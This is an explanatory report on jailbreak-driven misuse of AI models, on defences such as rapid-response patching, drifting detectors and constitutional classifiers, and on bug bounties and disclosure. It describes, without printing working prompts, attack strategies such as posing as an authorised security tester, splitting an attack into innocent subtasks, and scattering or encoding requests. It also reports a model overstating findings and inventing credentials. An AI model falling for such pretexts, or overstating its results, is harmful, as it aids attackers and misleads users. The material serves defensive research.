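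The hacktivist with the stolen keys, a French speaker working alone, attacked European political parties, media and think tanks in the spring of 2026. Anthropic reports that he used Claude to develop an attack on an undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, and that the attack worked on at least four sites. He also took about 140,000 records, some of which revealed people's political opinions. Anthropic presents him as an example of AI turning low-level hacktivists into advanced attackers, but it does not measure what he could do before he had Claude, and he built his own tools to find keys and spread his traffic across them. His case is therefore better evidence that AI lets one person do the work of several than that it lets a beginner do the work of an expert.

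### The state-linked campaign of November 2025

Anthropic's most prominent case involved attackers who were already capable. In November 2025 it disclosed a campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it attributed to the Chinese state. The attackers told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security company, and they split the attack into tasks that each looked innocent. They targeted about thirty organisations and got into a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a handful of important decisions. The model also overstated its findings and sometimes invented credentials, so the attackers had to check its results. The account comes from Anthropic's own investigation, and outside security researchers complained that the company had released too little technical detail for them to confirm it.

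The group's skill lay mainly in the software it built around the model. Guru and colleagues gave GTG-1002 a risk score of 100 out of 100, although it used 30 hacking techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts used. Its agents could run standard testing tools, interpret the results and choose the next step, which linked the techniques into a continuous attack. According to Anthropic, anyone can now download public frameworks that reproduce much of that software. If so, less skilled attackers can get the hard part of a state operation the same way they get a jailbreak.

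The state-linked group GTG-1002, the Mexican hackers and bandcampro, a man whom researchers called low-skilled, all told essentially the same lie, that they were doing authorised security testing. The lie can be worded in many ways, so it is hard to block by recognising known prompts. It works because real testers make the same requests, and a model in a conversation can't check who is asking. In response, Anthropic routes some of the riskier dual-use work through a programme that verifies defenders' identities.

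### Jailbreak lessons in Boko Haram

Extremists have passed on jailbreaking skill through training as well as text. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, mention reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak models, and say that Russian cybercriminals have also used jailbreaks. They do not specify which Russian case they mean, but bandcampro and Trim both fit. The investigators identified each as a Russian speaker, which does not establish where either lives.

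The Boko Haram claim comes from a study by Antonia Juelich, a University of Cambridge researcher who held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members in northeast Nigeria. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* summarises her account. Foreign trainers, some with links to Islamic State, came to the camps between 2023 and 2025 and taught selected commanders how to prompt and jailbreak chatbots. One session brought together 30 to 50 leaders and chosen fighters. The trainers supplied laptops, set up accounts and gave further help when a model refused.

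Both main factions then set up AI units. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, says they had five to 20 people, while Dnews' *«Απλώς ρώτα το Grok»*, a Greek news report, mentions one with 23. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools, so they sent questions to the unit, whose members queried the models and sent back answers. The unit did for its fighters what a wrapper does for its customers. A fighter could benefit from a jailbreak without ever having seen a chatbot, and he would rank lowest in any classification of attackers by the skill of the person who uses the answer.

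The former members credited AI with more powerful explosives and better-coordinated attacks by smaller groups. Some of the help may not have required a jailbreak. For example, *Boko Haram Uses AI to Make Bombs, Plot Operations* (Aleke, 2026), citing The New York Times, reports that the group asked how to make motorcycles jump over defensive trenches, a question that could also have a harmless purpose, such as stunt riding. Other requests, on explosives design and attack planning, were plainly the kind that safeguards are meant to refuse.

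Juelich did not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities, and she does not claim that it made any otherwise impossible attack possible. She relied on former members' memories and had no chat logs to show what the models answered. Some members probably exaggerated. One told her the group had received answers on everything, while others described refusals and how they dealt with them. But members of two rival factions gave similar accounts of outside training and dedicated units, so they probably did not invent the main points. According to Dnews, researchers from Tech Against Terrorism also got into an online forum that supports Islamic State and found members advising each other on how to get round AI restrictions.

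The models in these accounts are old. Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* dates the latest interviews to mid-2025 and the group's first use of AI to 2023, when copied jailbreaks often worked on ChatGPT. The study did not test whether the same methods get past current safeguards. Its strongest lesson for developers is how persistent these users were. They had coaches, several accounts and years to keep trying, while a red-teamer playing a novice typically works alone and stops when the budget runs out.

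### Rates, skill and copied jailbreaks

Published cases are a poor guide to how common misuse is. Anthropic says in its 2026 report that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones it found. Companies choose what to disclose, and they can't report misuse that got past every safeguard unnoticed. Security firms have a commercial interest in alarming findings, and developers have one in showing that they catch offenders. None of the reports gives the share of users who are offenders or the share of jailbreak attempts that succeed.

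Guru and colleagues come closest to measuring a trend. The share of banned accounts that they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months of their study to 56.1% in the second. Their score adds the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. They chose to add these because multiplying them would give a score of zero to someone who built working malware but had no known victim. A high score therefore indicates a worrying case but does not predict a successful attack.

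Better detection could explain part of the rise, as they acknowledge. Suppose there were 1,000 low-risk and 1,000 riskier attackers in each period. If Anthropic caught 600 of the low-risk group both times, but 300 of the riskier group in the first period and 760 in the second, the riskier share would rise from 33% to 56% with no change in the attackers. It seems unlikely that detection improved that much in six months, so some of the increase is probably real. The share of accounts seeking help with work inside a victim's network also grew, as one would expect if attackers were using the models more ambitiously.

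They also found that an attacker's technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of the risk score (0.28), so skill accounts for about 8% of the variation in the other components. This supports the view that unskilled people can get dangerous help, but the data cover only people whom Anthropic caught and had plenty of information about. A beginner who gave up after two refusals would probably have left too little to classify, and an expert who avoided detection would also be missing. Leaving out both groups could make skill look less important than it is.

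CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* mentions two Chinese undergraduates whose automated system found more than a dozen possible new software flaws in a month. Anthropic notes that one of them had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. The ShinyHunters affiliates belonged to an established criminal network. In most of these cases, AI let people with some relevant skill work faster and attack more targets. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) observes that companies' cyber thresholds focus on low-skilled attackers and generally do not discuss highly skilled, well-resourced groups. The published cases, chiefly bandcampro and the ransomware seller, support the concern about low-skilled attackers, but the cases as a whole also suggest that the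 thresholds leave out many of the people doing the most damage.

The cases rarely show whether a copied jailbreak was what got the model to help. The Mexican hackers kept arguing with the model until it helped, which took more than 1,000 prompts. Bandcampro's jailbreak was reusable, but nothing indicates that anyone else used it. Paid services and the Boko Haram training are better evidence of one person's skill helping others. *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*, published by Google's threat intelligence group in January 2025, describes a handful of attackers who pasted publicly available jailbreak prompts into Gemini with small changes. Their attempts failed. Google was reporting on its own safeguards and could count only the attempts it noticed, so its account would leave out any success it missed.

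## Patching published jailbreaks quickly

The public jailbreaks that Google caught attackers pasting into Gemini failed, which suggests that developers do block prompts that circulate widely. Blocking the exact text of a known prompt is easy, but blocking its rewordings before many people have used them is harder. In rapid response, the developer watches for new jailbreaks and, after seeing a few examples of one, updates a classifier or the model to try to block it and its variants.

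*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed patching jailbreaks quickly as an alternative to building a fixed defence that resists all of them. Attackers had publicly broken many fixed defences within hours of release, and a decade of work on a similar problem in image recognition had made little progress. A developer that can't prevent every jailbreak may still be able to limit how long each one works.

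### From one example to an update

The developer first has to notice the jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that finds jailbreaks through its output classifiers, reports on the internet and a programme that pays people to submit them. Peng and colleagues assume that a developer can recognise a harmful answer after the user has received it, using a check that is too slow or expensive to run during the conversation. The first users therefore get their answers before the developer can respond. The later check may also miss answers that are encoded or spread over several innocent-looking replies.

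The developer then generates variants of the jailbreak. Peng and colleagues gave a language model one example of a jailbreak and asked it to summarise the strategy, then write a new prompt that applied it to a different harmful request. They made 1,000 attempts per strategy. Some of the output was useless. For example, when asked to imitate an encoded request for help breaking into a network, the model wrote an encoded but muddled question about "secure access". A classifier trained on many such failures learns little about the attack.

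The developer can then retrain the main model, but Piet and colleagues note that this is so slow and expensive that a model's refusal training is often months behind the newest jailbreaks. Updating a separate classifier is much quicker. The developer can also add a new one, as Anthropic did after a report about Claude Fable 5. The main risk at this stage is that the classifier learns something superficial, such as the name of a fictional character, and misses the same trick in another story.

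An update that blocks more jailbreaks may also block more ordinary users. A classifier gives each prompt a score and blocks those above a threshold. The developer therefore runs the updated classifier on harmless prompts and adjusts the threshold until the system refuses no more of them than before. If the harmless prompts include few questions from chemistry students, for example, the developer will not see that the update has started to block these students.

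Finally, the developer ships the update. Even when the classifier works, the software around it can fail. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic test in which one tester seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. The classifier had flagged the harmful answers, but a programming error let users receive up to 128 more tokens (roughly 100 words) after each flag.

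The exposure window is the sum of the time these steps take. The developer that Clymer and colleagues describe updates its models every 24 hours, and can evaluate its patching separately from its other safeguards when it estimates risk. But the 24 hours begin only when the developer knows about the jailbreak. If noticing it takes ten days and the other steps take one day in total, halving the time for the other steps shortens the window from 11 days to 10.5.

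### The 2024 benchmark

Peng and colleagues built a benchmark to measure how well an update works after the developer has seen only a few examples of an attack. It covers six attack strategies. In one, a second model rewrites the request until a version succeeds. The others hide the request in a document or code, persuade the model to answer with a warning instead of refusing, fill the prompt with examples of compliance, approach the subject gradually over several messages, or put the request in a cipher. The researchers protected GPT-4o and two small open-weight models with Llama Guard 2, an input classifier from Meta, and then tested five ways of updating the defences.

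| Method | What the developer changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned classifier | Trains the classifier on the examples and their variants | Largest drop in successful attacks, and only a minimal rise in refusals |
| Text patterns | Has a model write search patterns that match the attack | Strong on the same form of attack, much weaker on altered forms |
| Prompt similarity | Trains a simple classifier on numerical summaries of prompts | Also much weaker on altered forms |
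| Examples for the classifier | Shows the classifier the five most similar known attacks with each prompt | Held up better on altered forms than the previous two |
| Added reminder | Appends text to the user's message to steer the model away from harm | Improved little with more variants |

Given one example of each strategy, the fine-tuned classifier cut the success rate by 99.6% for attacks of the same form and by 93.6% for altered forms. These are relative reductions, so if both kinds of attack had worked half the time, attacks of the same form would now work about 0.2% of the time and altered ones about 3.2%. Altered attacks would still usually fail, but they would succeed about 16 times as often.

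Much of the reduction in successful attacks came from the generated variants. When the researchers trained the classifier only on the original examples, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time on average across both kinds of test. With the full set of variants, the rate fell to about 1.3%. Using a stronger model to write the variants helped less, and not consistently.

The altered forms, however, used the same strategies with a different code, more examples of compliance, misspelled words or another type of document. The researchers had already given the classifier an example of each strategy, so the 93.6% measures only how well the update handles new forms of known tricks. They also prepared the test attacks in advance, so no attacker studied the update to find a way round it. They warn that attackers who know how a rapid response system works may find ways to exploit it.

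The low refusal rate may also make the method look better than it is. The researchers took harmless training prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and then measured refusals on the same collection. They acknowledge that the classifier may have done well partly because it had adapted to WildChat.

Peng and colleagues expect rapid response to work best against harms that require sustained use of a jailbroken model, because the developer then has time to act before much harm is done. If one answer is enough to cause serious damage, an update the next day comes too late.

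### How a detector ages

The benchmark simulates a single round of updating, but Piet and colleagues tested what happens over most of a year, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated between February and December 2023. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from their model of how visitors to JailbreakChat chose prompts, and the rest came from the collection behind *Do Anything Now*. They paired nearly every jailbreak with a different harmful request so that a detector could not succeed by memorising the requests.

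A detector trained only on the first month of data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Over the whole period, it caught 95.8% of jailbreaks with a threshold that wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts. A detector retrained every week caught 99.7% at the same false-alarm rate, reducing misses by a factor of about 14.

The weekly retraining needed no new human labels. The detector labelled each week's prompts, and the researchers added them to the training data as if every label were correct. This did as well as retraining on perfect labels. It worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly, so a new prompt was usually similar enough to an old one for the detector to recognise. Training on the new prompt then helped the detector recognise the next.

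Retraining was much less useful when the initial detector was poor. With only one week of human-labelled data, the detector could not reach a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. At 0.3%, it caught 97.3% of jailbreaks with weekly retraining, 95.6% with monthly retraining and 95.5% with none. Retraining only on the half of the data with its least confident predictions, to save money, was slightly worse than not retraining.

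Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% is high for a popular service. If a service receives a million prompts a day, of which 100 are jailbreaks, the detector would catch nearly all of the 100 but also flag about 1,000 harmless prompts. About ten in 11 flags would be wrong. A developer could reduce the damage by sending flagged prompts to a better classifier instead of refusing them.

The results are probably better than a developer could expect today, for two reasons. The 3,000 jailbreaks from JailbreakChat come from only 76 distinct prompts, so in any week the detector had already trained on many of the prompts it was tested on. The study also assumes that attackers write jailbreaks by hand, put everything in one message and don't know about the detector, which was true of most people who shared prompts in 2023 but isn't true of someone with an automated tool.

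Piet and colleagues tested a regularly retrained jailbreak detector on two kinds of automated attack that were not in its training data. Of the attacks that drew a harmful answer, it caught only 14% of one kind and 10% of the other. In live use the problem could get worse, because the detector would label the attacks it missed as harmless and then be retrained on those labels.

The researchers therefore built a second detector that checks a prompt's effect instead of its wording. For each prompt that has already drawn a harmful answer, a language model separates the reusable part from the question, and the system tries that part with ten other harmful questions. If the answers cover at least five types of harm, it classes the prompt as a universal jailbreak. This detector caught 79% of prompts from one automated attack and 51% from the other, but it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts,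 ten times the rate in the main test. Piet and colleagues suggest using it to bring possible new jailbreaks to human analysts, who could add the real ones to the main detector's training data.

### Classifiers trained on written rules

A developer can also train a classifier on what it wants to block, without waiting for examples of an attack. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic start with a list of rules in ordinary language, which they call a constitution. Rules for chemistry might allow explanations of school chemistry and forbid help with scaling up the production of restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training writes examples of allowed and forbidden questions and answers. Software translates and rewords these examples and applies known jailbreak techniques to them, and a model also invents new attacks. The researchers then train one classifier to check inputs and another to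 check the answer as the model writes it. To cover a new danger, they edit the rules and generate new data.

They tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours, a figure based partly on the hours they reported. None of the jailbreaks in their 113 reports got answers to all ten questions, even at half the detail an unguarded model gave. The best attempts mostly reworded the questions until they sounded innocent, or drew very long answers that scored points by including a lot of information. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai, too much for a real product.

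An improved version, which covered only chemical weapons, blocked more than 95% of automatically generated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. The attempts used techniques missing from the training data, so the result is good evidence that the classifiers generalise. The classifiers added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Refusals rose more for questions about chemistry. No human testers tried to break this version, so the 95% figure is weaker evidence than the prototype's result.

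Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that testers found four universal jailbreaks in a system of this kind with an acceptable refusal rate. The jailbreaks took an average of 27 hours each, by the testers' own account. So the prototype's success had probably depended a good deal on refusing nearly half of all requests.

Two families of attack got past the older system. One scattered pieces of the harmful request through harmless-looking material for the model to reassemble. The other made the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the question, which the output classifier never saw. Both also made the model's answers worse. Two attacks that combined these ideas reduced Claude Opus 4's score on graduate-level science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. Because of that difference, the researchers worry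 that attackers can find versions that harm the answers less.

The researchers responded with a new classifier that reads the answer together with the question, but at first it took 50% more compute to run than the old system. They then put a lighter classifier in front of it that passed on only suspicious exchanges. In the final version, they replaced the lighter classifier with a probe, which takes almost no compute to run. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the stronger classifier, and the system uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to block.

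| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Classifier that reads question and answer together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, stronger one for suspicious exchanges | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
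| Probe first, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

A serious jailbreak here is one that drew at least half the detail of an unguarded model on more than five of eight questions.

The clearest result is the reduction in computation. If the older system added about 24% to the computation needed to run the model, as in Sharma and colleagues' test, the newest would add less than 1%. Cunningham and colleagues also compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with Sharma and colleagues' 0.38%, but those figures come from different rules and samples. Within their own comparison, the rate fell from 0.073% to 0.05%, and the two intermediate systems refused even less often.

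The evidence that the newest system is harder to break is weaker because the counts are so small. If it were as easy to break as the older one, testers would find about 3.7 serious jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts on average, and they would find one or none about 12% of the time. The counts are also too small to show whether it differs from the two intermediate systems.

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the newest system without finding a universal jailbreak. They had also found none for the system that runs a low-compute classifier first, but experts outside the programme found one with a lot of effort and automated tools. Those experts might also find one for the newest system.

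### How far a patch reaches

For its *AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI rewrote public techniques instead of copying them. It expected the exact public prompts to be less effective because companies patch attacks that circulate widely, but it expected the underlying techniques to still work in a new form. FAR.AI did not test the original prompts against the rewritten ones, so the claim that the originals are less effective is a reasonable assumption. It fits Shen and colleagues' November 2023 finding that small changes in wording restored much of the success that ChatGPT's best-known jailbreaks had lost. The claim that the techniques still work has stronger support, since the rewritten versions produced hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

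The same techniques produced none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. This result, along with those on altered attacks and on techniques missing from the training data, is good evidence that some defences block whole families of attack.

The two findings are consistent if a patch blocks only what the developer built or trained it to recognize. A filter that matches text stops only that text, while a classifier trained on generated variants also stops other versions of the same trick. A classifier trained on rules about a subject can stop tricks that were not in its training data, because a question about nerve agents has the same subject however the user frames it, and the attacker has to hide that subject.

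Blocking one of the more than 100 million combinations in FAR.AI's library achieves almost nothing, whereas blocking one of the 23 components that carry the harmful request removes about one combination in 23. FAR.AI recommends that developers turn each jailbreak they find into a reusable template and include it in later tests, which follows the same logic as Peng and colleagues' variants.

A patch for one subject may do nothing for another. Grok 4.5 withstood the biological attacks that had worked on Grok 4.3 but did no better in the other four domains. FAR.AI does not report what xAI changed, but xAI probably added or strengthened a filter for biology, since a fix for the techniques themselves should have made them less effective in chemistry and hacking too. Rules for some subjects do little to stop a novice who wants help with a subject they don't cover. Extending the rules to more subjects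 would mean more refusals for people who work in them.

Retraining a classifier on a new jailbreak can take a day, but redesigning a system to stop a whole family of jailbreaks takes much longer. The papers describing Anthropic's first and second systems came out a year apart. FAR.AI attributes the strongest safeguards it tested to more than a year of repeated work on several layers of defence. In the meantime, a developer can block individual versions of an attack, but the weakness behind them remains.

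### Unseen and private attacks

An attack escapes these defences if it resembles neither the examples nor the rules the developer trained on. It then keeps working until somebody notices it, and how soon that happens depends largely on how many people use it.

A private group can keep a jailbreak off the forums that people monitor, but the company that runs the model still receives every prompt. The company needs something to make it look at the right ones. Suppose a later check flags 1% of the harmful answers that a new jailbreak obtains. If thousands of people use the jailbreak to get 10,000 harmful answers in a day, the company receives about 100 flags that day. If one person uses it to get 100 harmful answers and tells nobody, there is about a 37% chance that the company receives no flags. The true chance may well be higher, because a disguise that gets past the check once will probably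 get past it again.

Peng and colleagues point out that users may expose a new jailbreak by trying it on something trivial before they use it for anything dangerous. This is likely when thousands of curious people have the prompt. A careful group with one project has less reason to experiment, and could do so on an open-weight model without being monitored.

Rapid response therefore works best against the jailbreaks that are easiest for novices to find. Novices can also get new jailbreaks from paid services or semi-private Discord servers, and rapid response does much less against these. Each time a seller replaces a blocked jailbreak, the developer has to detect the new one separately.

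Attackers can also automate the search for replacements. Someone with the Boundary Point Jailbreaking tool could rerun it after each update, although it makes so many queries that the developer may be able to ban the accounts before the search succeeds. This research has not settled whether updates can outpace such a search. Peng and colleagues prepared their attacks before the update, Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers did not know about the detector, and Anthropic's testers adapted their attacks to systems that were not updated in response.

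## Reporting jailbreaks: disclosure rules and bug bounties

A developer may take months to notice a jailbreak that only a few people use, but can start on a fix the same day if the finder reports it. Finders are more willing to report a jailbreak if they know whom to tell and what they gain or give up by doing so. Software companies and security researchers worked out a system for reporting ordinary software flaws decades ago. AI developers have adopted parts of that system, more fully for flaws in their code than for jailbreaks.

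### Coordinated disclosure in software

Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to the company that makes the software. The researcher stays silent for an agreed period, called an embargo, while the company writes and releases a fix. After that, the researcher publishes the details. Reporting privately keeps the flaw from criminals, and the approaching publication date gives the company a reason to hurry. Once the details are published, people who run the software learn that they should update it, and the researcher gets credit. Some companies also pay for reports through programmes called bug bounties.

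Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe this system as a compromise that researchers and companies reached after a long struggle, with embargoes that usually lasted a few months. Researchers could still tell other affected companies privately during the embargo. Since 1988 the CERT Coordination Center, an independent body at the Software Engineering Institute in the United States, has taken reports, arranged fixes among all the affected companies and published advisories afterwards, so no single company can suppress a finding indefinitely.

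Anthropic follows these norms when it finds flaws in other organisations' software, and aims to share details publicly after 30 days for the most serious flaws and 45 days for the rest, or after a patch comes out. Its rules for outsiders who find flaws in its own systems are similar in spirit. In its May 2026 policy, Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days, not to sue researchers who act in good faith, and never to stop them reporting similar flaws to other companies. Researchers may publish once Anthropic confirms the timing in writing. The policy sets no deadline for that confirmation, although it refers researchers to the disclosure guidelines of HackerOne, which hosts the programme. The policy excludes jailbreaks, which researchers can report to a separate email address.

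### How jailbreaks differ from software flaws

Finding a jailbreak usually breaks the developer's rules because, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out, trying to get harmful answers violates usage policies. A developer's promise not to sue may not protect the finder, because the programmes that make such promises often exclude jailbreaks. An independent researcher who reports a jailbreak therefore usually has to admit to breaking the rules.

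Evidence that a jailbreak works can also be dangerous. Someone who breaks into a program can prove it by making the program open a harmless file, but the proof of a biology jailbreak is the harmful answer itself, which is convincing only if it is correct and detailed. The company needs a specialist to judge the answer and a secure way to receive it, and the researcher can't include it in a public write-up.

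It is less obvious when the embargo should end for a jailbreak than for a software flaw. Software companies have to announce a fix so that customers install it, but users of a hosted model have nothing to install, which removes the most urgent reason to publish. There are still weaker but important reasons, since other companies may have the same weakness, other researchers can learn from it, and customers and lawmakers may want to know how often safeguards fail.

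Jailbreak fixes are also usually partial. After Amazon researchers reported a way to make Claude Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities, Anthropic trained a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases, and that what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. The 99% figure doesn't cover altered versions of the technique. A researcher and a company could therefore disagree in good faith about whether a jailbreak is fixed, and so about whether the embargo should end.

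The same jailbreak may also work on several companies' models. Each AI developer has its own classifiers and training, so each has to build its own fix, whereas one corrected version of a shared piece of faulty code can serve every product that uses it. Anthropic asks finders to send a separate report to every affected company, but some companies may take longer than others to fix the problem, or never reply. If the finder publishes after the first fix, people can still use the attack on the other models, but waiting for every fix lets a company that never replies keep the finder silent indefinitely. Software researchers deal with this by publishing after a deadline, whether or not every company is ready. That is harder to justify when the published attack could get instructions for a weapon.

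### The biology bounties

OpenAI and Anthropic both pay for universal jailbreaks in biology. The table also includes Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks.

| Programme | Reward | Who can take part | What finders may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology, since July 2026 | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, less for partial success | Applicants OpenAI accepts | They sign a non-disclosure agreement |
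| Anthropic, biology, terms of March 2026 | Up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak | Applicants Anthropic accepts | Only that the programme exists and that they take part in it, unless Anthropic agrees to more |
| Anthropic, cyber, since mid-2026 | None | Anyone | Their findings, once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic |

OpenAI first ran its bounty in separate rounds. In the July 2025 round, participants had to find one prompt that made the model answer ten biology and chemistry questions, starting from a fresh conversation. OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first to succeed and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers using several prompts. The next round, for GPT-5, also required that the prompt not set off OpenAI's moderation. For GPT-5.5, in April 2026, the company cut the questions to five and kept the top prize at $25,000. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) made the programme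 permanent and doubled the reward. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and need a ChatGPT account.

Anthropic's maximum bounty has also risen, from $15,000 in its 2024 round to $25,000 in its 2025 round. Both rounds tested safeguards it had not yet released. The current terms, in *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), cover the classifiers that protect Anthropic's latest model. Accepted participants get free access to a copy of that system and a confidential list of harmful biology questions. Anthropic pays on a sliding scale, based on how detailed and accurate the system's answers are.

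How well a bounty pays depends on how hard the system is to break. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, testers needed an average of 27 hours to find each universal jailbreak against an earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers. At that rate, a $35,000 prize pays about $1,300 an hour. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the newest version without finding one. If the next 1,736 hours produced exactly one, the same prize would average about $20 an hour across everyone who had tried. Skilled people can earn more than that elsewhere, so they would need some other reason to take part.

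Bounty rules also affect whether people report further jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* offered the full prize only for the first universal jailbreak. Someone who found a different one later might get a smaller award at OpenAI's discretion, although the company needed to fix that one too. Anthropic pays for each new universal jailbreak, which gives later finders more reason to report theirs.

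Bounties also have to compete with buyers who want to misuse a jailbreak. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic has argued that without legitimate, well-paid channels a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on a black market. The available figures suggest that bounties are competitive. WormGPT, one of the criminal chatbot services that Lin and colleagues studied, took in a little over $28,000 in two months. That is less than either company's maximum bounty, and WormGPT's operators also had costs and some risk of arrest. However, a seller can be paid every month for the same jailbreak and doesn't have to be accepted onto a bounty programme first.

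The companies have published few results from their bounties. Anthropic's researchers have reported detailed results for tests of particular classifiers, such as the 2024 prototype. But neither company's announcement of its current biology programme gives the number of jailbreaks found, the prizes paid or how long fixes took. If a bounty has found nothing, an outsider therefore can't tell whether the safeguards are strong or few capable people have tried.

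### Anthropic's open cyber programme

In mid-2026, after the US government had restricted Fable 5 over the Amazon report, Anthropic launched a programme for security researchers to report possible jailbreaks of the model's cyber safeguards through HackerOne. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone can submit one without signing a confidentiality agreement, and that finders may report the same jailbreak to other companies and publish it once they have agreed the timing. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports. It has said it is creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock, and that it will notify the government of significant jailbreaks and share the new safeguards for independent testing.

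Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic treats cyber more openly than biology because it faced more outside pressure over cyber, not because the risks differ. The timing fits their explanation, but there are other reasons to treat the two subjects differently. Security researchers are used to publishing, and much of what a cyber jailbreak produces also helps defenders, who can fix the flaws it uncovers, while there is no comparable patch for a pathogen. This is a good reason to keep harmful biology answers secret, but it doesn't explain why a participant can't say that a biology jailbreak existed and has since been fixed.

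### Companies without a programme

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting flaws, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. These programmes cover traditional security problems such as data theft and unauthorised access to other users' accounts.

Google's stated reason is that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and it relies on reporting tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools and found that a user can give a response a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but gets no acknowledgement and can't follow what happens next. A user can also fill in a form explaining why the content is illegal in their country, but the form carries a warning that Google may take no action. Both tools are for reporting a particular response, and don't let the user describe a method that works on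 hundreds of questions.

They also dispute Google's reason, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Peng and colleagues' benchmark supports them for known kinds of attack. Google has a point about deeper weaknesses, which take much longer to fix, but a slow fix isn't a reason to turn reports away. A company that expects a repair to take a year has more need to know about the problem early, and it could block the reported version in the meantime.

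xAI tells people to email model problems to a safety address. Barton-Cooper did so in October 2025, reporting a universal jailbreak. He included screenshots of several harmful replies and redacted evidence that the model had given clear, step-by-step guidance on making a chemical weapon capable of mass destruction. He received only an automated reply. This is his own account, and the company may have acted on the report without telling him. Even so, a finder who hears nothing doesn't know whether to keep waiting, send more evidence or warn someone else.

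Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may partly explain such silence. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a developer might avoid documenting its models' risks because the record could later help someone prove negligence. A company that acknowledges a report of a dangerous jailbreak and then fails to fix it has created such a record. There is no direct evidence that this fear motivated xAI, and having too few staff to answer reports would produce the same result.

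The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies' safety practices, gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment in its summer 2026 index. Meta got a D+ and SpaceXAI a D-. The category covers much more than jailbreak reports, which may be why Google got the same grade as OpenAI and Anthropic, which pay for such reports.

### Confidentiality and private grading

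Barton-Cooper and Gleave mainly object that participants in the biology bounties can never talk about what they found. Anthropic's terms forbid participants to disclose jailbreaks without its consent, even after they are resolved. The restriction also covers the questions, the classifiers, the models and the identities of other participants. Anthropic, however, may use and publish whatever participants submit, indefinitely. OpenAI's nondisclosure terms for GPT-5.5 covered all prompts, replies, findings and communications.

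These terms may prevent someone who finds a jailbreak from warning other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is unclear whether someone who reports a jailbreak under one company's agreement may also report it to other companies whose models it breaks. If not, the agreement blocks warnings about the attacks for which they are needed most. Such a restriction seems to conflict with Anthropic's general policy, which asks researchers to report a shared flaw to each affected company. A participant would need to ask Anthropic or pay a lawyer to find out which rule applies.

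Confidentiality has a good purpose. Anthropic says the agreement protects the programme's confidentiality, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that publishing a jailbreak before the fix could cause serious harm. If the question list leaked, developers could train models to refuse exactly those questions, which would make it useless as a test. A list of the biology questions a company considers most dangerous could also help someone planning an attack. A jailbreak can still be dangerous after it is fixed, since a small change of wording may revive it and it may still work on another company's model.

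These reasons justify keeping the prompt, the questions and the harmful answers secret, but not the fact that somebody broke the safeguards in March and the company fixed the problem in April. Hiding that fact also benefits the company, which can advertise that its safeguards resisted outside testers while keeping the exceptions private. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that the current agreements protect companies' reputations more than they protect the public.

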